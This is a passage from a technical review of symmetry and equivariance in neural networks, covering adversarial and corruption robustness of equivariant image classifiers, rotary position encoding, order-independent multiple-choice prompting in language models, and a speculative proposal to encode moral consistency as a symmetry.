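Noise, blur and fog are not members of a symmetry group, so any benefit of equivariance against them has to be measured. Early studies often found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but the two were trained differently. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Yutong Bai and colleagues, 2021) matched the training more closely. Convolutional networks trained with the transformers' recipe were about as robust to adversarial attacks as the transformers. On out-of-distribution images, including corrupted ones, the transformers kept an advantage, which Bai and colleagues attributed largely to self-attention. The architectures differ in much more than shift symmetry, so this comparison does not isolate its effect.

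In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) added equivariant layers to small convolutional networks. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 photographs, and also attacked the corrupted images. The parallel designs run ordinary and equivariant layers side by side, and the cascaded design runs them in sequence. The table gives the average accuracy under the two weakest attacks.

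| Network | Attack strength 0.01 | Attack strength 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.28% | 1.34% |
| Parallel, rotation | 13.59% | 3.28% |
| Parallel, rotation and scale | 2.95% | 0.05% |
| Parallel, rotation and scale, weighted sum | 3.01% | 0.07% |
| Cascaded, rotation | 2.76% | 0.10% |

Only one of the four equivariant designs beat the ordinary network in this table, although the abstract says that equivariant models consistently improve robustness on all the datasets, including CIFAR-10C. That one design did better on all 19 corruptions at the weakest attack strength, but its average accuracy was not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. The parallel design with rotation and scale, which was the most robust to attacks on uncorrupted images, did worse here than the ordinary network.

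The test combines corruption with an attack, so it doesn't measure how well the networks handle corruption alone. It therefore doesn't support a general claim that equivariant layers help with corrupted images.

### Perturbations outside the group

A classifier can be invariant to rotation whether or not it is robust to other changes, as two classifiers of points in the plane show. Both use only a point's distance r from the origin, so both are exactly invariant to rotation about the origin. One assigns class A if r is less than 1. The other rounds 1,000r down to a whole number and assigns class A if the result is even, so moving any point 0.001 farther from the origin changes its class.

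Both classifiers put the point (0.5005, 0) in class A. The first keeps it there until the point has moved by about 0.5, whereas the second changes its class when the point moves outward by 0.001. Invariance requires the class to stay the same around each circle, but the class can change in any way from one circle to the next.

To change the prediction, an attacker has to move an input by roughly the margin divided by the gradient. The margin is the gap between the predicted class's score and the next highest, and the gradient measures how quickly that gap can change as the input changes.

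Wang and colleagues argue that equivariance limits the size of the gradient. By their theorem, for transformations such as rotations, the gradient has the same size at every transformed copy of an input. This makes the network equally robust in every orientation, but its gradients could still be steep everywhere. They also argue that averaging over the group of transformations smooths the gradient.

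Averaging can shrink the margin even more, however. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) give an example with two grey images of d pixels each, one with a white dot and the other with a black dot in the same place. Grey pixels have the value 0, white 1 and black −1.

A classifier that reads only the dot's pixel gives the white-dot image a score of 1 and has a gradient of size 1. The attacker must change the image by a distance of 1, which means painting the dot grey. Averaging this classifier over all shifts produces one that reads the mean brightness of the image. Its gradient falls to 1/√d, but its score falls to 1/d, so the attacker's distance is

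(1/d) / (1/√d) = 1/√d

For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a white dot, the distance to the decision boundary is 1/28, or about 0.036. Darkening every pixel by slightly more than 1/784 changes the classification, although the dot is still plainly visible. Singla and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers and, under some assumptions, for infinitely wide two-layer convolutional networks. Ordinary trained networks behaved similarly.

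Random noise exposes the same weakness. If each pixel receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean-brightness classifier gets the white-dot image wrong about 36% of the time, while the one-pixel classifier almost never does.

But these two classifiers solve different tasks, since the one-pixel classifier fails when the dot moves. Any linear classifier that recognises the dots in every position has a margin no larger than the mean-brightness classifier's.

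A nonlinear rule that classifies an image by the pixel furthest from grey avoids the problem and is still exactly shift-invariant. To fool it, an attacker has to lower the white dot to 0.5 and darken another pixel to −0.5, a distance of about 0.71 for an image of any size. Shift invariance therefore doesn't have to make a classifier fragile, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does in trained networks.

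### Shift invariance in trained networks

The cleanest experiment by Singla and colleagues used a convolutional network with one layer of 1,000 filters, trained on handwritten digits. They varied only the padding around the image. Without padding, each filter fits the image in just one position, so the network is fully connected. With the most padding, it is almost completely shift-invariant. As padding increased, the share of predictions unchanged by a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, and the more invariant networks were less robust to attacks.

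Larger networks followed the same pattern. Among the convolutional networks compared on ImageNet, AlexNet was the least consistent under shifts (78%, against more than 85% for the others) and the most robust. Two vision transformers, with consistencies of 84% and 78%, withstood attacks much better than two convolutional networks with 87% and 88%.

Singla and colleagues conjecture that the transformers are more robust because they lack built-in shift invariance. Bai and colleagues' result suggests that the training recipe explains at least part of the difference. Gruver and colleagues also found that convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than vision transformers of equal accuracy.

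Singla and colleagues also found a case where the effect reverses. They trained networks on synthetic signals and measured how far, on average, an attack had to move a signal to succeed. The table gives their results for 50 signals per class.

| Signals in each class | Fully connected network | Shift-invariant convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at right angles to one another | 0.113 | 0.033 |
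| Waves of different frequencies | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a random signal produces copies that point in many new directions. A shifted sine wave is always a mixture of the same sine and cosine, so shifts add no new directions. Singla and colleagues tentatively suggest that invariance reduces robustness when it spreads the data over more dimensions, which reduces the margin. If they are right, the effect of a symmetry on adversarial robustness depends on the data, and a result for shifts of photographs may not carry over to rotations of molecules.

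Wang and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They trained convolutional networks of four and ten layers without adversarial examples. A ten-layer network with only equivariant convolutions classified 73.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a one-step attack of strength 0.01, and 65.0% under a stronger attack that takes many small steps. The parallel design with rotation and scale was the most robust of their five main designs.

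The theory doesn't explain that ranking. The parallel designs include an ordinary branch, so they are not equivariant as a whole and the theorems don't apply to them. The ten-layer cascaded and weighted designs also contain equivariant layers, yet at higher attack strengths their accuracy fell below 15% under the one-step attack and almost to zero under the stronger one. Both attacks follow the network's gradient, so a network with uninformative gradients can resist them even when adversarial images exist nearby. An attack that doesn't use gradients would be a useful check.

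### Training for both kinds of robustness

Kamath and colleagues argue that robustness to rotations and shifts trades off against adversarial robustness. Their theorem uses artificial data with one strong feature, which agrees with the correct label with probability p and which the transformations leave alone. There are also many weak features, which the transformations reorder. If a classifier's accuracy under attack is at least 1 − η, its accuracy under random transformations is at most

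ηp/(1 − p)

With p = 0.9, accuracy under transformations can be at most 45% when accuracy under attack is 95%, but the limit rises to 90% when accuracy under attack is 90%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature can reach 90% on both measures, as long as the attack is too weak to reverse that feature. The theorem rules out exceeding p on both measures at once, a much narrower conflict than the general claim suggests.

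In their experiments, both ordinary and rotation-equivariant convolutional networks became more stable under rotation and less stable under attack as the random rotations in their training images grew larger. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, had the opposite effects. The following results are for the ordinary VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with attacks that change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

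| Training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy, upright | Accuracy, randomly rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 92.9% | 34.0% |
| Rotated images | 0.0% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial | 44.9% | 80.1% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial, then rotated images | 0.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Adversarial on rotated images | 32.8% | 54.6% | 53.7% |
| Rotated images, then both with gradually increasing difficulty | 37.2% | 66.6% | 63.0% |

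Training the network for one kind of robustness and then the other made it lose the first. Training for both at once lowered accuracy on upright images to 54.6%. Gradually increasing the rotations and the attack strength gave better results on all three measures, so part of the conflict came from the training procedure.

This trend is weaker evidence against built-in symmetry than against wide augmentation. The researchers varied the range of rotations in the training data but kept each architecture fixed, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of an equivariant layer. Designers often build in a symmetry to reduce the need for augmentation, but a network that is exactly symmetric only under quarter turns still has to learn the angles in between.

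An earlier study, *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020), instead trained classifiers on images altered to retain mainly the features useful to an adversarially robust network. These classifiers handled spatial transformations worse than classifiers trained on the original images, even when the architecture was designed for spatial robustness.

### Guarantees for equivariant tasks

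Most tests of adversarial robustness check whether a small change to the input leaves the output nearly unchanged. This standard does not suit tasks such as predicting the forces on a molecule's atoms. Rotating a molecule by 180 degrees can move its atoms a long way without changing the molecule itself, and the predicted forces should rotate with it.

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, propose a definition that allows for this. The attacker may first nudge an input x to a nearby x′, at most a distance ε away, and then apply any transformation g from the task's symmetry group. The prediction is robust if undoing g on the output always gives a result within δ of the original prediction:

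distance between f(x) and g⁻¹·f(g·x′) ≤ δ

If a model is equivariant to rotations, then g⁻¹·f(g·x′) = f(x′) for any rotation g, so rotating the input and then undoing the rotation on the output leaves the result unchanged. A proof that the model withstands every nudge up to ε therefore also covers every nudge followed by a rotation. Without equivariance, the proof would have to deal with the rotations as well. Equivariance extends the guarantee to more inputs, but it does not increase ε.

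Schuchardt and colleagues obtain the guarantee for small input changes using randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of the input and combines the outputs. To keep the symmetry, both the noise and the way of combining outputs must respect it. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction respects rotational symmetry.

PointNet and DGCNN, two point cloud classifiers that ignore the order of the points, both kept an accuracy above 80% on ModelNet40 after smoothing, but DGCNN had much stronger robustness guarantees. Since the two share this permutation symmetry, something else in their design or training accounts for the difference.

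They also smoothed an equivariant model of molecular forces, trained on 1,000 configurations of each molecule. The guaranteed limits on the change in force were, on average, 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's ordinary test error. However, the nudges were no larger than 2 femtometres (0.00002 Å), which is 5,000 times smaller than the 0.1 Å at which Bigi and colleagues assume a molecule's energy changes noticeably. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but its range is too small to be much use in a simulation.

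The designer also has to know the task's symmetry in advance. For handwritten digits, a guarantee that covers all rotations would require the same answer for a 6 and a 9. Schuchardt and colleagues add that non-equivariant models, such as vision transformers, perform better on some tasks.

### Robustness and scale together

Brehmer and colleagues, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, and Favaro and colleagues fitted scaling laws for prediction error or classification loss, not robustness. The robustness experiments mostly used small networks or compared finished models of different designs. None of these works fits a robustness scaling law for both an equivariant model and an unconstrained one.

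The test on rotated photographs, which used two model sizes, comes closest to showing how robustness changes with scale. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H roughly doubles the parameters, and the standard network loses 12.6 points instead of 13.4. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both networks trained on the same 1.3 million images, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of more data.

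For the group's own transformations, the exactly invariant model's loss is zero at every size. Gruver and colleagues found smaller equivariance errors in larger and better-trained classifiers, which suggests that an ordinary model's loss falls as its size and training data grow, but how fast it falls is unknown. For attacks and corruptions, neither model's loss curve is known in advance, so a scaling study would have to measure both.

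## Symmetry in language models

General-purpose language models drive research on scaling, and they mostly process text. Text has two symmetries that designers can state exactly, though neither is a rotation or reflection. The relationship between two words seldom depends on where the pair appears in a document, and some lists, such as the options in a multiple-choice question, have no meaningful order.

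### Rotary position encoding

Word order matters, so designers have to break attention's permutation symmetry, but they can keep part of it. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position encoding, which keeps the symmetry under shifts by rotating each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position.

In two dimensions, let R(φ) be a rotation by the angle φ. A query q at position m becomes R(mθ)q, and a key k at position n becomes R(nθ)k, where θ is a fixed angle. Transposing a rotation reverses it, so the attention score, before scaling, is

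(R(mθ)q)·(R(nθ)k) = qᵀR(−mθ)R(nθ)k = qᵀR((n − m)θ)k

The score depends on the positions m and n only through their difference, n − m. Suppose the rotation per position, θ, is 30 degrees, q is (1, 0) and k is (0, 1). With the query at position 5 and the key at position 3, the rotated vectors point at 150 and 180 degrees, and the score is cos 30°, or 0.87. At positions 105 and 103, the score is the same. If the query and key trade positions, it becomes −0.87, so the score also depends on which token comes first.

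A real attention head splits its queries and keys into many such pairs of numbers. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) explains that the angle per token falls from one radian for the fastest pair to about a ten-thousandth of a radian for the slowest. Fast pairs separate neighbouring tokens, and slow pairs encode long distances.

EleutherAI's *rotary embeddings*, a 2021 blog post from an open research group, compares the method with two older ways of encoding position. The absolute method learns a separate vector for each position. The relative method, from the T5 language model, adds a learned number to each attention score, depending on the distance between the two tokens. The two model sizes were trained on different text, so losses can be compared only within a column.

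| Position method | Scores symmetric under shifts | Loss, about 125 million parameters | Loss, about 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | No | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| T5 relative | Yes | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| Rotary | Yes | 2.759 | 2.173 |

Much of rotary encoding's lead must come from how it represents distance, because shift symmetry alone doesn't explain the lead. The T5 method has the same symmetry but improves on absolute positions by only 0.008 and 0.017, while rotary encoding gains a further 0.042 and 0.050.

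Rotary encoding also avoids the hardware objection, because the attention score is still an ordinary dot product. EleutherAI measured an overhead of 1–3%. Most recent open-weight language models use rotary encoding, according to *Jet-Long* (2026). It is therefore a built-in symmetry that has remained in use as models have grown, though it is a much smaller symmetry than spatial rotation.

### What the causal mask and the context window break

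The scores depend only on relative position, but the attention weights also depend on absolute position. With a causal mask, each token divides its attention among itself and the tokens before it. If all scores are equal, the second token in a text gives its predecessor a weight of 1/2, and the hundredth gives its predecessor 1/100.

In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured this leakage in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They tested how much absolute position helped predict attention after accounting for relative position. Removing the causal mask from the trained models cut the effect to 9–35% of its original size. Much of the rest comes from the first token, which can attend only to itself and so gives later tokens a fixed reference point. The leakage is mostly confined to the first 25 or so tokens, so shift symmetry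 holds well in the rest of a long text.

Texts longer than the context window cause a different problem. Shift symmetry covers the same distances at new positions, but a text longer than any in training also contains new distances. According to a calculation Li describes, 36 of the 128 dimensions in each head of Llama 2 never complete a full turn within its training length of 4,096 tokens. Longer texts therefore produce angles that did not occur in training. *Jet-Long* gives a second cause, which is that attention spreads over more and more irrelevant tokens.

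Training a model without position encoding doesn't solve the problem of length extrapolation. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), a rotary model failed at 16,000 tokens, and a version without position encoding degraded sharply by 32,000. Rescaling the rotary angles restored much of the lost ability to retrieve information.

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) instead removes the encoding after pretraining and briefly retrains the model at its original length. The resulting models handled much longer texts. According to the paper, position encoding supplies a bias that speeds up training and is hard to learn from data, but it later holds the model back. This resembles Sutton's pattern, except that the obstacle is text length rather than compute. Some developers now leave out position encoding in only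 some layers, and *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) lists Command R7B and SmolLM3 among these models.

### Making the order of options irrelevant

Language models often change their answer to a multiple-choice question when someone reorders the options. Position encoding is one cause, and the causal mask is another, because it lets later options attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that the mask alone produced a bias towards early positions.

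*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduced Set-Based Prompting, which removes both causes without retraining the model. Every option starts at the same position number, and no option can attend to another. The table shows a question A, two one-token options B and C, and a final token D from which the model answers.

| Token | Ordinary position | Ordinary attention | Set-based position | Set-based attention |
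|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A | 1 | A |
| B | 2 | A, B | 2 | A, B |
| C | 3 | A, B, C | 2 | A, C |
| D | 4 | A, B, C, D | 3 | A, B, C, D |

Swapping B and C doesn't affect D, so the answer stays the same. The options can't be numbered or lettered, because that would reintroduce an order.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. They asked each question with the options in normal and reversed order, and compared set-based accuracy with a lower limit, the share of questions a model got right in both orders, and an upper limit, the share it got right in at least one. On a common-sense test, set-based accuracy fell between these limits for every model except the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. This standard is lenient because the lower limit is below the accuracy of either order alone. On a harder knowledge test, Llama 3's set-based accuracy was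 about as low as its accuracy with the worst of all 24 orders.

The models had never seen inputs in this format, and training on it helps. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B on set-based questions. The fine-tuned models were then tested on common-sense questions not used in the fine-tuning. They answered more of them correctly in the set-based format than the original models had answered correctly in at least one of two orders. The base model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, rose only from 12.66 to 12.76. The accuracy gain depended on using a loss that pushed the correct answer's score above the others, as ordinary next-token training lowered accuracy.

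Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, also removed the causal mask within the prompt, so that the question can attend to the options. They fine-tuned five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each of four benchmarks. The results for Gemma 2B are typical:

| Benchmark | Ordinary model, average order | Ordinary model, worst order | Set-LLM, any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 84.1% | 76.8% | 84.3% |
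| ARC-Challenge | 55.2% | 23.7% | 57.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.3% | 69.6% | 79.9% |
| SIQA | 74.8% | 63.0% | 75.4% |

Exact consistency did not reduce average accuracy here. Symmetry doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. On ARC-Challenge, removing the causal mask without making the model order-invariant already gave 57.6%. The consistency guarantee also required 32-bit arithmetic, because reordering the options changes the order of additions, and at lower precision the rounding errors build up from layer to layer.

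### A controlled comparison

The most thorough test concerns decision models, which read a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them, including OpenAI's Decisions API, in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every order of the options they tried. On difficult knowledge questions, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy by this standard. Scale helped little, since a model with 27 billion parameters lost only about three percentage points less than one with 2.2 billion.

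The Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options but only 44.2% with 151. Part of that drop comes from the measure, because the researchers tried as many orders as there were options. A model with an independent 99% chance of success in each order would succeed in all four 96% of the time, but in all 151 only 22% of the time.

They then compared eight remedies on one 1.7-billion-parameter model. Tree attention is essentially Set-Based Prompting, with the options as separate branches that share the question. The figures below are averages over seven datasets. The drop is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy, in percentage points.

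| Method | Average accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9% | 10.4 |
| Augmentation, four passes with new orders | 67.7% | 9.5 |
| Four passes with the same order | 67.1% | 14.2 |
| Averaging over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 |
| Encoding each option without the question | 60.5% | 0 |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8% | 0 |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 |

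Augmentation appears almost useless when compared with the untreated model, which was trained for one pass, but it cut the drop by a third compared with a model trained for four passes in a fixed order. Repeating the data seems to have cancelled most of augmentation's benefit. Tree attention eliminated the drop without lowering average accuracy, but each training step took about 20% longer. A version with four billion parameters raised accuracy to 74.3%.

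Sorting the options alphabetically would also make the answer independent of their original order, with any model and almost no extra computation. This method, called canonicalisation, is not among the eight remedies. But it would leave the position bias in place, so rewording an option could move it up the list and change the answer. The sorting also has to happen outside the network. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that attention-only models with a causal mask can't learn to undo a shuffle, even when the input describes the shuffle.

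Blocking attention between options makes it harder for a model to compare them. *LightDecision-1* (2026) describes decision models with 4 and 27 billion parameters that encode the options separately, then let them attend to each other in extra layers that preserve the order symmetry by using no position information. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies shared positions and blocked attention to models that also process images.

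No one appears to have published a test of built-in order symmetry in a general-purpose model at frontier scale, or a scaling law that compares models with and without it. Built-in symmetry may also be less necessary on easy questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study that tested four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors for a bias to show.

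### Why paraphrases do not form a group

A reliable model should also give the same answer when someone rewords a question. Equivariant layers rely on operations that are known and reversible, such as reordering answer options, but paraphrasing is neither.

Nobody has a complete list of the paraphrases of a sentence, so a designer can't derive which weights a layer should share. Many rewordings also have no inverse. Shortening "the meeting is at three on Tuesday" to "the meeting is on Tuesday" may be harmless for some questions, but the time can't be recovered from the shorter sentence. Whether a substitution preserves meaning depends on context. "Doctor" can replace "physician" in most sentences about hospitals, but not in "physician has nine letters".

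Small changes in meaning can also add up. Suppose a designer treats "warm" as equivalent to "hot", and "hot" as equivalent to "scalding". An exactly invariant model must then treat "warm" and "scalding" bathwater alike, since f(a) = f(b) and f(b) = f(c) imply f(a) = f(c).

Swapping "doctor" and "physician" wherever they occur gives a group structure, because the swap is its own inverse. But the swap is wrong in some sentences, so building it in would impose a symmetry that doesn't always hold. Averaging over paraphrases doesn't give an exact guarantee, because a program that generates ten paraphrases of a question will usually generate a different ten if the question is reworded. Augmentation or a symmetry loss can still encourage consistency, but only for the kinds of rewording in the training data.

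### Moral consistency as a symmetry

A more speculative proposal is to use equivariance to align AI systems with moral and legal principles. It treats a principle as specifying which changes to a situation should leave a judgement unchanged and which should change it in a matching way. If a model advises reporting Anna to the police for embezzlement, it should give the same advice about Omar in identical circumstances, with only the name changed. In this example, the transformation g in the equivariance equation swaps the names.

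Built-in symmetry is meant to help a language model learn more from each correction. A model that learns it is wrong to kill someone and then eat a sandwich should not have to learn separately that it is wrong to kill someone and then eat a burrito. The supporting evidence is an analogy with computer vision, where Winkels and Cohen reported in 2019 that an equivariant network needed about a tenth of the usual training data. The proponent presents the idea as a research direction, with no experiment on a language model and no method for building in a moral principle.

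Swapping names is the easiest case because it is reversible. A program could replace names with placeholders before the model reads the text and restore them afterwards. But names sometimes matter, for example when an attacker chose a victim because of the ethnicity their name suggested. Someone has to decide which differences are morally irrelevant, and moral disputes are often about exactly that. The symmetry also guarantees only that judgments are consistent, so a model that approved of embezzlement no matter who committed it would still satisfy the symmetry.

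Conflicts between moral principles are harder still. The proposal suggests combining principles using the algebra that combines rotations and translations. Those transformations belong to a single group, and one network can be equivariant to all of them. But if two principles require different judgements of the same case, no function can satisfy both, and the algebra doesn't determine which should take priority.
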